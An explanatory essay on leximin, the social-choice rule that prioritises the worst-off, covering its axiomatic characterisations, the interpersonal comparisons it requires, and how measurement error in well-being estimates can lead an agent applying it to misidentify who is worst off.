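# Leximin with estimated well-being: comparing people and finding the worst-off under measurement error

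## Leximin and the estimates it relies on

Leximin is a rule for ranking outcomes by how well off the people in them are, starting with the worst-off. One outcome is better than another if its worst-off person is better off. If the worst-off people in both are equally badly off, leximin compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on until it finds a difference. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin", after the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Economists in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests into one ranking, worked out its properties in the 1970s, largely in response to the philosopher John Rawls. Computer scientists have since used it as an objective for algorithms that divide goods, pick committees or train classifiers.

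Leximin requires a number for each person's well-being in each outcome. Most of the theory takes these numbers as given, but a ministry, charity or artificial agent applying the rule has only estimates of them.

### Ranking from the bottom up

Suppose three people have well-being levels of 40, 20 and 70 in outcome A, and 25, 60 and 30 in outcome B. Leximin sorts each list from lowest to highest, giving 20, 40, 70 for A and 25, 30, 60 for B, and then compares the lists place by place, starting with the lowest. B's lowest level is 25 and A's is 20, so leximin ranks B as better. The comparison stops there, even though A has the larger total and higher levels in the other two places.

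Outcome C has levels 55, 25 and 25, or 25, 25 and 55 when sorted. B and C tie in the lowest place, but B has 30 in the second place and C has 25, so leximin ranks B above C. Maximin, the simpler rule that leximin developed from, compares only the lowest place, so it counts B and C as equally good.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, give the formal version. Write $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$ for the sorted levels in one outcome and $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$ for those in the other. The first outcome is better exactly when there is some place $m$ with $u_{(m)} > v_{(m)}$ and $u_{(h)} = v_{(h)}$ for every $h < m$. (Terminology varies: some computer scientists call this rule "leximax", a word that d'Aspremont and Gevers keep for the opposite rule, which starts from the best-off.)

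The sorting makes it easy to miss that leximin requires comparisons between different people. The worst-off person in A is the second on the list and the worst-off person in B is the first, so ranking A against B means judging whether the second person's life in A is worse than the first person's life in B.

Leximin also takes no account of how much the better-off lose. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, points out that the rule ranks (3, 2) above both (10, 1) and (4, 1), though the better-off person loses seven points in the first case and one in the second. The number of people who lose doesn't matter either. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022), which studies the rule as an objective for algorithms, gives an uncomfortable example. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule ranks an outcome in which every group gets 0.01 above one in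 which a single group gets 0 and all the others get 1.

A gap of 0.01 is well within the error of most measurements related to well-being. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, state formally that leximin violates continuity, the condition that small changes in people's levels should not produce large changes in the ranking. For example, if the 25 in B fell to 24.9, or were mistakenly measured as 24.9, leximin would rank C above B, even though C is five points lower in both other positions.

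The best-known principle related to leximin is Rawls's difference principle. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) holds that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. His "lexical" version moves up from the worst-off exactly as leximin does, but he expects that the ties it settles will not come up in practice. The principle applies to the basic institutions of a society, compares representative members of social positions, and measures advantage by primary goods: rights, opportunities, income, wealth and other things that people want whatever else they want. Rawls concedes "a certain arbitrariness" in identifying the least advantaged, and suggests counting either everyone with roughly an unskilled worker's income and wealth or less, or everyone below half the median. He later limited the group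 to people who take full part in economic cooperation and left severe disability to other principles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains. Scholars usually equate the difference principle with leximin, but Boyer argues that it is neither leximin nor maximin. Widening the group beyond the single worst-off person may change less than one would expect, since *Who are the least advantaged?* shows that several plausible ways of doing so lead back to something close to leximin, provided that the resulting rankings contain no cycles.

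### Levels and gains

Leximin uses only level comparisons, which are judgements that one person is better or worse off than another. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being and uses only gain comparisons, which are judgements that one person gains more from a change than another gains or loses.

Suppose a policy would raise Mira's well-being from 2 to 4 and lower Tom's from 9 to 8. The sum rises by one and the lowest level rises from 2 to 4, so the policy is an improvement under both utilitarianism and leximin. If we square every number, Mira goes from 4 to 16 and Tom from 81 to 64. Mira is still worse off than Tom, so the policy is still an improvement under leximin, but the sum now falls, so it is worse under utilitarianism. If we instead add ten to Mira's original scores and leave Tom's alone, she goes from 12 to 14. Her gain is still two points and Tom's loss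 still one, so the policy is still an improvement under utilitarianism. But Tom is now the worst-off and the lowest level falls from 9 to 8, so the policy is worse under leximin.

Blackorby and Bossert note that leximin rankings don't change when the same increasing transformation is applied to everyone's well-being. So a questionnaire that overstates everyone's well-being by the same amount, or bunches high scores together while keeping their order, won't change a leximin ranking. But an error specific to one person or group can reverse it.

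Level comparisons seem to require less information than comparisons of gains, as Arrow (1973) said in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*. Maximin needs statements of the form "individual A is worse off than individual B", but it does not need a common unit for measuring each person's gains. Arrow also asked what observation could settle such a statement, and had no answer. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once a planner may compare people at all, any difference in how hard the information is to get is illusory.

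Sen saw a different advantage in comparing levels rather than gains. A person's level of well-being can be observed, if well-being is observable at all, whereas a gain is counterfactual because it compares how things are with how they would be if the person had more. This advantage holds for someone judging outcomes that already exist. But an agent choosing what to do must predict levels in outcomes that do not exist yet, which requires some idea of how its help would affect the person who receives it.

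Comparing how badly off people are can pick out different people from comparing how much they would gain. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied a charity's cash transfers in rural Kenya, using data on 4,749 eligible households. For each household they predicted how little it would consume without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. The half they predicted to be most deprived consumed 45% less per head than the half they predicted to benefit most, but the transfer raised consumption 64% more in the half predicted to benefit most. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive there unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". Leximin is about as redistributive as a ranking can get, so this result doesn't refute it for someone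 who already accepts it, but it gives an idea of how much consumption gain is lost by giving priority to the worst-off.

### From a life to a choice

Several steps separate how well a person's life is going from what an agent does about it, and each can fail in a different way.

The agent, or whoever builds it, first has to adopt a standard of well-being, such as pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or an index of primary goods. "True well-being" here means a person's level by that standard. Different standards can identify different people as worst off. Sen considers a disabled person who gets less well-being than others from the same income. Leximin applied to utility gives this person more income, but the difference principle gives neither more nor less on account of the disability, because an index of primary goods does not measure it. One problem with using utility is that leximin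 then also gives more to people who need champagne and caviar to reach an ordinary level of contentment. Choosing a bad standard is a moral mistake that better data will not reveal.

The agent must next measure well-being, which is rarely recorded directly, so it uses a proxy in its place, such as income or health spending. Arrow gives an example of a proxy that tracks the wrong thing. A haemophiliac needs about $4,000 of treatment a year (in 1973 dollars) to be even roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. If this person has the same income as a healthy neighbour, even perfectly accurate income figures would show the two as equally well off. For Rawls, income is part of the standard by which people are compared, so the same figures can be the target of measurement in one theory and a flawed proxy in another.

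A proxy can mislead because of how it is constructed. Haushofer and colleagues included a food security index built from survey answers about going without food, and more deprived households seemed to gain more from the cash on this measure. But the index appeared to reflect food per person, and every household had received the same sum, so larger households were bound to show smaller effects. The pattern reversed when total food consumption was used instead.

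From the measurements the agent forms an estimate, the number it will use as the person's level. Often this is a prediction: the Kenyan study worked from characteristics such as household size, because full consumption data are too expensive to collect for everyone. A simple way to write the result is

$$x_i = t_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the estimate for person $i$, $t_i$ the true level, $b_i$ a systematic error and $e_i$ a random one. Random error is the bad night's sleep before the interview. It goes up as often as down, and averaging repeated measurements shrinks it. Systematic error is still there on the tenth interview. If $b_i$ is the same for everybody it does not matter to leximin, for the reason that squaring everyone's numbers did not matter. If the members of one community describe hardship more stoically than their neighbours do, $b_i$ is higher for all of them and they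 drop out of the bottom ranks together. A proxy that tracks the wrong thing also produces errors that repetition cannot remove, and these follow whatever the proxy leaves out, as the haemophiliac's medical bills do.

Leximin is applied last. It adds no error of its own, but it doesn't reduce the errors in the estimates, because the single lowest estimate decides the ranking, however unreliable it is. That estimate also tends to be too low, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

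Much of the discussion of leximin-like rules for AI leaves these steps out. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,508 people across five online studies to choose a principle for an AI assistant in a tree-harvesting game. In four of the studies, people who did not yet know their own position in the game were more likely than those who did to choose that the assistant help the most disadvantaged players. But the experimenters had assigned the positions, from severely disadvantaged to most advantaged, so nobody had to work out who the disadvantaged players were.

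### Five people and ten points

Suppose an agent can give one of five people a benefit worth ten points. The "floor" in the table is the level of whoever is worst off after the person in that row receives the benefit.

| Person | True level | Estimate | Error | Estimated floor if helped | True floor if helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 38 | +8 | 29 | 34 |
| Ben | 34 | 36 | +2 | 29 | 30 |
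| Carla | 50 | 29 | −21 | 36 | 30 |
| Dev | 60 | 62 | +2 | 29 | 30 |
| Ewa | 70 | 66 | −4 | 29 | 30 |

An agent that applies leximin to the estimates helps Carla. According to its estimates, this raises the floor from 29 to 36. The floor actually stays at 30, Ana's level. Helping Ana instead would have raised her to 40 and the floor to 34, Ben's level. The agent's error is misidentification, because it treats Carla as the worst-off person when Ana is.

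The estimates are informative, since their correlation with the true levels is about 0.78 and they place the two best-off people correctly. The mistake would not matter to a utilitarian, because total well-being is 254 whoever gets the ten points. But it matters under leximin, because it loses the whole improvement in the lowest level of well-being.

Correcting Carla's 21-point error is not enough to direct the benefit to Ana, who is the worst off. Suppose the agent interviews Carla again and corrects her estimate to 50. The lowest estimate is now Ben's 36, two points below Ana's 38, so the benefit goes to Ben and the lowest true level stays at 30. Ana's and Ben's true levels are only four points apart, so errors of eight and two points are enough to reverse their order. Leximin still ranks helping Ben above helping Carla, because the second-lowest true level becomes 44 instead of 34. Maximin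 ranks the two choices equally.

The table doesn't show why Carla's estimate was so low. She may have been interviewed on a terrible day, a prediction model may score everyone in her district too low, or the estimate may be based on income while she lives comfortably off savings. A second interview would help only in the first case.

All of this assumes that Ana's 30 and Carla's 50 lie on one scale. May an agent compare different people's levels of well-being at all? If so, what happens when its comparisons contain error?

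## Theorems on the comparisons leximin needs

Social choice theorists ask which rules a planner can use if the planner can make some comparisons of well-being but not others. They mostly leave it to philosophers to say whether different people's levels of well-being can be compared. Their theorems show which comparisons leximin needs, and more recent work shows how much of the rule is left when some of those comparisons are missing.

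### Numbers that carry the same information

Invariance conditions require the social ranking to be the same for any two sets of well-being numbers that carry the same information about how people fare. Temperature scales illustrate the idea. Since 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, it would be odd for the choice of scale to affect whether someone opens a window.

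Which comparisons are possible determines when two sets of numbers carry the same information. If nobody can compare Mira's level with Tom's, then adding 5 to all of Mira's numbers leaves the information unchanged. D'Aspremont and Gevers defined six conditions, each requiring the ranking to stay the same under a particular kind of change to the numbers. In the table, $u_i$ is person $i$'s number, every $\beta$ is positive, and a subscript $i$ marks a quantity that can differ from person to person.

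| Change that must not affect the ranking | Comparisons that survive the change | Leximin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate increasing function for each person | One person's levels | fails | fails |
| $\alpha_i + \beta_i u_i$ (own zero, own unit) | One person's levels and gains | fails | fails |
| $\alpha + \beta_i u_i$ (common zero, own unit) | In effect, the same as the row above | fails | fails |
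| $\alpha_i + \beta u_i$ (own zero, common unit) | Different people's gains | fails | passes |
| One increasing function for everybody | Different people's levels | passes | fails |
| $\alpha + \beta u_i$ (common zero, common unit) | Different people's levels and gains | passes | passes |

The first three rows are equivalent. Everyone's scale starts from the same zero in the third row, but this allows no more comparisons than the second. Suppose we add 1 to everybody's numbers and then double only Mira's. Her zero has moved by two points and everyone else's by one. By repeating such steps we can put people's zeros wherever we like, so a common zero helps only if something else fixes where it is.

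The first two rows coincide because of a further condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes the ranking of two outcomes depend only on people's levels in those two, so there are only two numbers per person. Blackorby and Bossert show that a change of zero and unit can match the effect of any increasing function on two numbers, because a straight line passes through any two points.

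An example shows the difference between the fourth and fifth rows. Option x gives two people 3 and 6, and option y gives them 5 and 5. Leximin ranks y first because its lowest level is 5 and x's is 3. The sum also ranks y first, by 10 to 9.

Suppose we add 5 to the first person's scale. The options become (8, 6) and (10, 5). The sums are 14 and 15, so y is still ahead by one point. But the lowest levels are now 6 and 5, so leximin ranks x first. As with the ten points added to Mira's scores earlier, the shift changes who is worse off but not how much anyone gains. Adding anything more than 2 would have been enough. (Reward models trained separately on different groups' preferences have arbitrary zeros of this kind too.)

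Raising each of the original numbers to the fourth power turns option x into (81, 1296) and option y into (625, 625). Leximin still ranks y first, but x now has the larger sum, 1,377 to 1,250. Squaring or cubing the numbers would have left y with the larger sum.

Level comparisons add a lot of information. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, liken well-being numbers to a set of contour maps, one per person. Without comparisons between people, each map shows which way is up, but nothing connects it to the other maps. Level comparisons connect the contours, and gain comparisons require information about how steep the slopes are. In their count, with five people, two outcomes and no ties, a planner who knows only each person's own ranking can distinguish $2^5 = 32$ situations, while a planner who can compare levels can distinguish $10!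 = 3{,}628{,}800$, the number of ways to order all ten positions (each person in each outcome).

### Without comparisons between people

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 concerns a planner who knows only how each person ranks the outcomes. Arrow wanted a method that works for any combination of individual rankings, satisfies independence, and follows everyone's preference when they all agree. The only method that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which the same person's preferences always decide. D'Aspremont and Gevers read the theorem as a result about the first row of the table. Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the size of each person's own gains doesn't help. This follows from the straight-line argument.

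In a version directly relevant to leximin, Blackorby and Bossert state that no ranking can treat people impartially, rank an outcome higher when everybody is better off, and also satisfy the condition in the first row.

A case with two people shows why. An impartial planner must count (3, 6) and (6, 3) as equally good, since the same two numbers have only changed owners. If levels are not comparable, the planner can also relabel each person's numbers separately, as long as the order of that person's numbers stays the same. Relabeling the first person's 6 and the second person's 3 as 5 turns (6, 3) into (5, 5) and leaves (3, 6) unchanged, so (3, 6) and (5, 5) are equally good. Relabeling both of those numbers as 4 instead shows that (3, 6) and (4, 4) are equally good. But then (5, 5) and (4, 4) must be equally good, although both people are better off in (5, 5).

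So an agent that accepts the invariance condition and cannot compare people's well-being at all has to give up leximin and every other impartial rule that respects unanimous improvements.

### What follows from gains, and from levels

D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a planner who can compare gains but not levels must rank outcomes by the sum of well-being. Their proof assumes independence, strong Pareto, anonymity (the requirement of impartiality), and the invariance condition in the fourth row of the table. Strong Pareto counts an outcome as better if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

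Comparing (3, 6) with (4, 5) shows how the proof works. Since each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 3 from the first person's numbers and 5 from the second person's. This leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are equally good by anonymity, so (3, 6) and (4, 5) are equally good too. By strong Pareto, (5, 5) is better than (4, 5), so it is also better than (3, 6). Repeating the subtraction and the appeal to anonymity shows that any two outcomes with the same sum are equally good, however unequal one of them is.

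If the planner can compare people's levels of well-being but not their gains, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin by adding two conditions. Separability says that people unaffected by a choice should have no influence on it. A minimal equity condition excludes only leximax, the rule that gives priority to the best-off.

Their argument considers conflicts between two people, one of whom is worse off than the other under either option. Suppose the worse-off person would rise from 2 to 3 while the better-off person would fall from 9 to 8. Only the order of the four numbers is meaningful, so the planner cannot distinguish this case from one in which the worse-off person rises from 2 to 2.01 and the better-off person falls from 1,000 to 3. The planner must therefore decide both cases the same way.

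The planner cannot call these conflicts ties either. If the rise to 3 balanced the other person's loss, a rise to 2.5 would too, since the order of the numbers is the same. But then the planner would rank the worse-off person having 3 no higher than their having 2.5, with everything else equal, which contradicts strong Pareto. So either the worse-off person wins every conflict of this kind or the better-off person does. Minimal equity rules out the second possibility, which leaves leximin.

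In this derivation, leximin ignores the size of losses because of a restriction on information, not because of a special concern for the badly off. A planner who treats the size of gains and losses as meaningless cannot judge that a loss is too large.

### Hammond's equity condition

A second route to leximin starts from a moral premise that the economist Peter Hammond proposed in 1976 for the same kind of conflict. Suppose one person is better off than another both before and after a change, and the change raises the worse-off person, lowers the better-off one and affects nobody else. Under Hammond's condition, the change does not make things worse. As Sakamoto (2020) notes in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, this holds no matter how much the better-off person loses for a slight improvement in the other's life.

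D'Aspremont and Gevers use a slightly stronger version, in which the change is always an improvement. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this version together with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. This characterisation requires neither separability nor an invariance condition.

The equity condition is about two people, but applying it repeatedly settles cases with many. Suppose four people are at (1, 9, 9, 9). The first person rises to 1.3 while the second falls to 3, then rises to 1.6 while the third falls to 3, and finally rises to 2 while the fourth falls to 3. Each step is an improvement by the equity condition, so (2, 3, 3, 3) is better than (1, 9, 9, 9). With smaller steps for the first person, the chain could include a million losers.

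Since this theorem has no invariance condition, it applies even to a planner who can measure gains perfectly. Better information about gains therefore gives no reason to drop leximin to someone who accepts Hammond's condition, though it does to someone who adopted leximin only because gains seemed incomparable. But the condition still requires level comparisons, because it applies only when one person is worse off than the other both before and after the change. The condition is also very close to what critics of leximin deny. D'Aspremont and Gevers call it "extremist" and mention "cogent examples" against it by the economist John Harsanyi.

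The same premise explains why leximin is so sensitive to small errors. In Sakamoto's two-person argument, strong Pareto implies that (1, 3) is better than (1, 2). But if the first person's level in (1, 2) rises even slightly, say to 1.000001, Hammond's condition and strong Pareto together imply that this outcome is better than (1, 3). The ranking jumps as the first person's level rises above 1, and no rule that satisfies both conditions can avoid a jump like this. Maximin avoids it, but only by giving up strong Pareto and treating (1, 3) and (1, 2) as equally good.

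### When levels and gains are both comparable

D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that leximin saves information in practice. They concluded that a planner who can compare people at all should be able to compare both levels and gains (the last row of the table). Leximin and the sum both satisfy that condition, and D'Aspremont and Gevers ended their paper by asking which other rules do.

Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved a theorem in 1978 about rules for at least three people. As Blackorby and Bossert state it, any rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity, separability and invariance under a common zero and unit is either leximin or "weakly utilitarian", meaning that it follows the sum of well-being whenever the sums differ. Richer information therefore leaves only a choice between absolute priority for the worst-off and no priority at all, except perhaps in breaking ties.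 Adding continuity rules out leximin and leaves only the sum, a result that Blackorby and Bossert credit to Eric Maskin.

Sakamoto attributes this stark choice to separability, which he considers the least defensible of the conditions. He replaces it with a weaker condition, which disregards ranks that have the same level in both outcomes but lets the levels of unaffected people matter in other ways. He also requires that an equal transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person never makes things worse, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. He calls the rules that meet these requirements generalised leximin. Each rule divides the ranks into blocks, takes a weighted sum of the levels in each block, and compares these sums in order from the bottom block up. Within a block, lower ranks weigh at least as much as higher ones. The rule is leximin if every block contains one rank, and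 a weighted sum if a single block contains everybody.

For example, with weights of 2 for the lower of two people and 1 for the higher, (5, 5) scores 15, (3, 6) scores 12, and (3, 20) scores 26. The worse-off person gets priority, but a large enough gain for the other can outweigh it. Such a rule is not separable, because a bystander's level can change the ranks of the people affected, and so their weights. This family is attractive for an agent with noisy estimates, because a rule that treats the bottom tenth of people as one block does not depend on the single lowest estimate.

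### A rule that counts heads

The argument from level comparisons to leximin assumes that a planner who can compare only levels must satisfy the invariance condition in the fifth row. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, denies this. His counterexample, Headcount-then-Leximin, ranks one outcome above another if it has more people above a chosen level of well-being, and uses leximin to break ties.

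The rule requires only judgements about who is above or below whom. It satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, but it violates the invariance condition. If the special level is 5.5, then (3, 6) beats (5, 5), because one person is above the level in the first outcome and nobody is in the second. If we square everybody's numbers, the outcomes become (9, 36) and (25, 25). Both people are now above 5.5 in both outcomes, so the rule applies leximin and the second outcome wins.

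Whether this is a fault depends on what the squaring represents. If it only changes the labels, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the special level also needs a new label, 30.25, and the first outcome still ranks higher. If the squared numbers describe people who are actually better off, a different ranking may be reasonable. The usual framework cannot separate these cases because it contains only the numbers, not what they stand for. Nebel therefore replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being themselves. In that setting, an invariance condition is a substantive claim about how to respond to real changes in people's lives, and an inability to measure gains does not establish it.

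Nebel argues that the rule uses only level comparisons, even though it needs a special level. He draws an analogy with the Mohs scale, which only orders minerals by hardness. A collector who accepts only rocks above a certain Mohs number is still treating the scale as just an ordering. Nebel does grant that, other things being equal, a theory that satisfies the general principle behind the invariance conditions is preferable to one that violates it.

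If Nebel is right, an agent that can compare only levels has options besides leximin and leximax. It could use Headcount-then-Leximin, which first counts the people below a poverty line. This weakens the argument from limited information but not the argument from Hammond's condition, because Headcount-then-Leximin violates that condition. With the poverty line at 5.5, moving from (3, 6) to (5, 5) narrows the gap between the two people, but the rule ranks it as a change for the worse because it puts both of them below the line.

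### Comparisons with gaps

So far the planner has been able to compare everyone's levels of well-being or no one's, but people seem able to make some comparisons and not others. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that if Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, it is hardly controversial that Zara is better off. If their circumstances are roughly equal, it may be impossible to say who is better off.

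Sen had looked for a middle way in 1970, starting from comparisons of gains. As Pivato describes it, Sen's method takes weighted sums of people's well-being under a range of weights, and one option counts as better only if its sum is higher under all of them. For x = (3, 6) and y = (5, 5), y has the higher sum when the first person's weight is more than half the second person's. If the range includes weights on both sides of that point, the method ranks neither option above the other. If every set of weights is allowed, a change can count as better only if it hurts nobody. The method becomes ordinary utilitarianism when just one set is allowed.

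Pivato does something similar for levels. He starts with an incomplete ordering of all the states a person could be in, where a state includes both circumstances and psychology. The ordering must agree with each person's own preferences. For any state of one person, it must also rank some states of every other person as better and some as worse. It can leave other pairs of states unranked.

From this he defines an approximate version of maximin. On this version, outcome B is at least as good as outcome A if, for every person in B, there is somebody in A who is definitely no better off. The same person in A can be matched with several people in B. If the ordering has no gaps, this is ordinary maximin, because the worst-off person in A can be matched with everyone in B.

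The definition can also be stated in terms of a hedometer, Pivato's name for a hypothetical instrument that measures anybody's well-being on one scale. Under mild technical conditions, B is at least as good as A on approximate maximin exactly when B's lowest reading is at least as high as A's on every possible hedometer that agrees with the comparisons we are sure of. One could also start from a jury whose members each make their own complete comparisons, and keep only those on which they all agree. Unanimity is necessary because comparisons accepted by only a majority, or even two thirds, can form a cycle.

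In one of Pivato's models, two people's units match but their zeros differ by an unknown amount. All we know is that the difference is at most $\delta$. Someone at level $r$ is then definitely worse off than the other person at level $s$ only if $r + \delta < s$. Suppose that the two can share ten points in any way, so that the efficient outcomes satisfy $b_1 + b_2 = 10$. With exact comparisons maximin selects (5, 5). Pivato proves that, with approximate comparisons, an efficient outcome survives exactly when

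$$|b_1 - b_2| \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 2$, this leaves every split from (4, 6) to (6, 4).

The split (3, 7) is excluded because (4, 6) beats it. The first person is better off at 4 than at 3, and the second person at 6 is definitely better off than the first person at 3, since 3 + 2 is less than 6. But (5, 5) doesn't beat (4, 6). The second person's scale might run two points too high, and then the true levels would be (4, 4) for (4, 6) and (5, 3) for (5, 5), so moving to (5, 5) would lower the worst-off person's level from 4 to 3. If levels run from 0 to 10, a comparison accurate only to within two points is therefore enough to exclude four fifths of the possible splits.

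The same model applies to the five people in the earlier table, where Ana is truly the worst-off but Carla has the lowest estimate. Ana's estimate was 8 points too high and Carla's 21 too low, so their scales are in effect misaligned by 29 points. If the agent knew only that no two people's scales differ by more than 29 points, Carla's estimate of 29 would put her definitely below Dev at 62 and Ewa at 66, but not below Ben at 36 or Ana at 38. Approximate maximin would therefore rule out giving the ten points to Dev or Ewa, but it would not settle whether to help Ana, Ben or Carla. The agent would avoid confidently helping Carla by mistake, but would still have to choose one of the three.

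The gaps in the ordering have two possible explanations, which Pivato calls epistemological and metaphysical. On the epistemological reading, there is a complete and true ordering of everyone's levels, but we know only part of it. On the metaphysical reading, there is no such ordering, and it may be meaningless to ask which of two similar people is better off. Pivato compares this with asking which of two distant events happened first. In classical physics, either one happened first or they were simultaneous, even if our clocks are too inaccurate for us to tell. In special relativity, some pairs of events have no order. Pivato does not commit to either reading, though he admits that the talk of hedometers fits the epistemological one better.

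This difference matters in practice for an agent that works with estimates. If the gaps come from ignorance, better data can shrink $\delta$ and make a verdict possible. If there is no fact about whether Ana is worse off than Ben, further interviews with them are a waste of time, and it is unclear whether choosing Ben would be a mistake.

Leximin is harder to approximate than maximin, because it may have to compare levels at more than one rank. Take three people with levels (1, 5, 7) in one outcome and (1, 6, 6) in another, and again let $\delta$ be 2. The first person is definitely the worst-off in both outcomes, at the same level, so approximate maximin ranks the outcomes equally. Leximin then compares the second-lowest levels. If the scales are perfectly aligned, the second outcome is better, by 6 to 5. But if the second person's numbers are 1.5 points too low, the true levels are (1,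 6.5, 7) and (1, 7.5, 6), and the first outcome is better, by 6.5 to 6. So leximin gives no verdict if we require all possible hedometers to agree.

Pivato (2013), in *Social welfare with incomplete ordinal interpersonal comparisons*, defines versions of maximin and leximin for an incomplete ordering of people's well-being levels, and gives axioms that characterise each. Pivato's *Aggregation of incomplete ordinal preferences with approximate interpersonal comparisons* (2010) characterises approximate versions of the two rules when people's own preferences are also incomplete. So leximin can be used without a complete ordering of everyone's levels, but it then ranks only some pairs of outcomes.

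### Noisy comparisons under risk

A planner who is unsure how people's levels of well-being compare might still assign probabilities to the possible comparisons. Pivato (2013), in *Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, studies both this case and incomplete comparisons, for policies with uncertain results. Both of his models lead to utilitarianism, not leximin.

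The working version, Pivato's *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010), shows how this happens in the noisy case. There is a true scale on which everyone's well-being is comparable, but the planner doesn't know it. Suppose that, if she did, she would satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, treat people alike, and prefer one policy to another whenever it gave everyone higher expected well-being. By Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, she would then maximise a weighted sum of people's well-being, with equal weights because she treats people alike. Suppose also that her ranking depends on people's levels in the same way whatever the true scale is, and that she averages over the possible scales by their probability. She then maximises the sum of everyone's expected well-being. To do this she needs the right probabilities, but she doesn't have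 to know anyone's true preferences.

In the example of (3, 6) and (5, 5), suppose there is an even chance that the first person's scores need 0 or 5 points added. Either way, the second option's sum is one point higher, so this uncertainty makes no difference to a utilitarian, though uncertainty about the first person's unit could. Under leximin, the second option is better if the correction is 0 and the first option is better if it is 5, and leximin itself provides no way to weigh these two possibilities.

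A defender of leximin has to reject at least one of Pivato's premises, and the premise about expected well-being is a likely candidate. Compare a sure (4, 4) with a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each person expects 5 points from the coin toss, so the premise implies that the planner should toss the coin. But the toss is certain to leave one person with 0. A planner who cares about how well off the worst-off person actually ends up will choose (4, 4) and reject the premise.

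A planner could instead apply leximin to people's expected levels and prefer the coin toss, since (5, 5) is better than (4, 4). This keeps the premise about expected well-being but violates expected utility theory. The outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good by anonymity, so expected utility theory requires a coin toss between them to be exactly as good as either. Leximin on expected levels ranks the coin toss above both.

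## Arguments about whether levels of well-being can be compared

Leximin requires comparing levels of well-being, but for much of the twentieth century most economists thought such comparisons were impossible. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", because each of us can introspect only on our own mind. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes this alongside an older passage in which the economist W. S. Jevons says that, for all we know, one mind could be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If that mind were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, its owner would make the same choices as anyone else, so we would never find out.

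People regularly compare each other's well-being, and they often agree. But Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, doubt that this agreement shows that utilities are comparable.

### Meaningless or unknown

Robbins objected that no observation can settle whether Ana is less satisfied than Ben. Arrow went further in 1951, writing that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". List argues that Arrow's claim does not follow from Robbins's. A question can have a true answer even if no evidence settles it, as many questions about the distant past do. Arrow's claim follows only if we also assume that there are no facts beyond what evidence can settle.

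List also argues that comparisons could still be possible even if there were no such fact. He draws an analogy with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine thought that the linguist could not determine which, however much speech they observed. Yet people translate successfully, because they follow long-standing conventions about which of the possible translations to use.

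List considers cases in which we have far more evidence than we do in reality. In the most favorable case, we know all of a person's choices and have a measurement, perhaps of facial expression or neural activity, that tracks the person's preferences perfectly. Even then, we have to assume that equal measurements in two people mean equal satisfaction. List thinks we can make comparisons by adopting an assumption like this, or by giving certain states of affairs a fixed moral significance. The analogy with language is weak in one respect, because speakers of a language already share their conventions, while people disagree about what makes a life go badly.

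The two claims correspond to Pivato's two explanations for gaps in an ordering of people's levels of well-being. If there is no fact about whether Ana or Ben is worse off, an agent cannot be mistaken about it until somebody adopts a standard. Robbins himself thought the dispute made little practical difference, and in a comment on the economist Roy Harrod, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he set out to show "how very slender" the implications of their differences were.

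### Would I rather be that person?

John Harsanyi and, later, Arrow himself tried to derive comparisons of well-being from preferences alone. Besides preferring some circumstances to others, people seem to have preferences about being other people in other circumstances, which economists call extended preferences. For example, someone might prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. If everybody would rather be Ben in Ben's situation than Ana in Ana's, that seems a good reason to say that Ana is worse off.

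Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think it is a mistake to object that nobody can coherently prefer to be someone else because this could never happen. A sick woman can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick, and she can likewise prefer to be someone else while knowing that she never will be.

A more serious problem is that people's extended preferences differ. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) says he would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and working conditions, than a financial adviser with the values and working conditions of that job. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows that as a financial adviser he would care less about knowledge, but he cares about it now, and his present values determine his preference.

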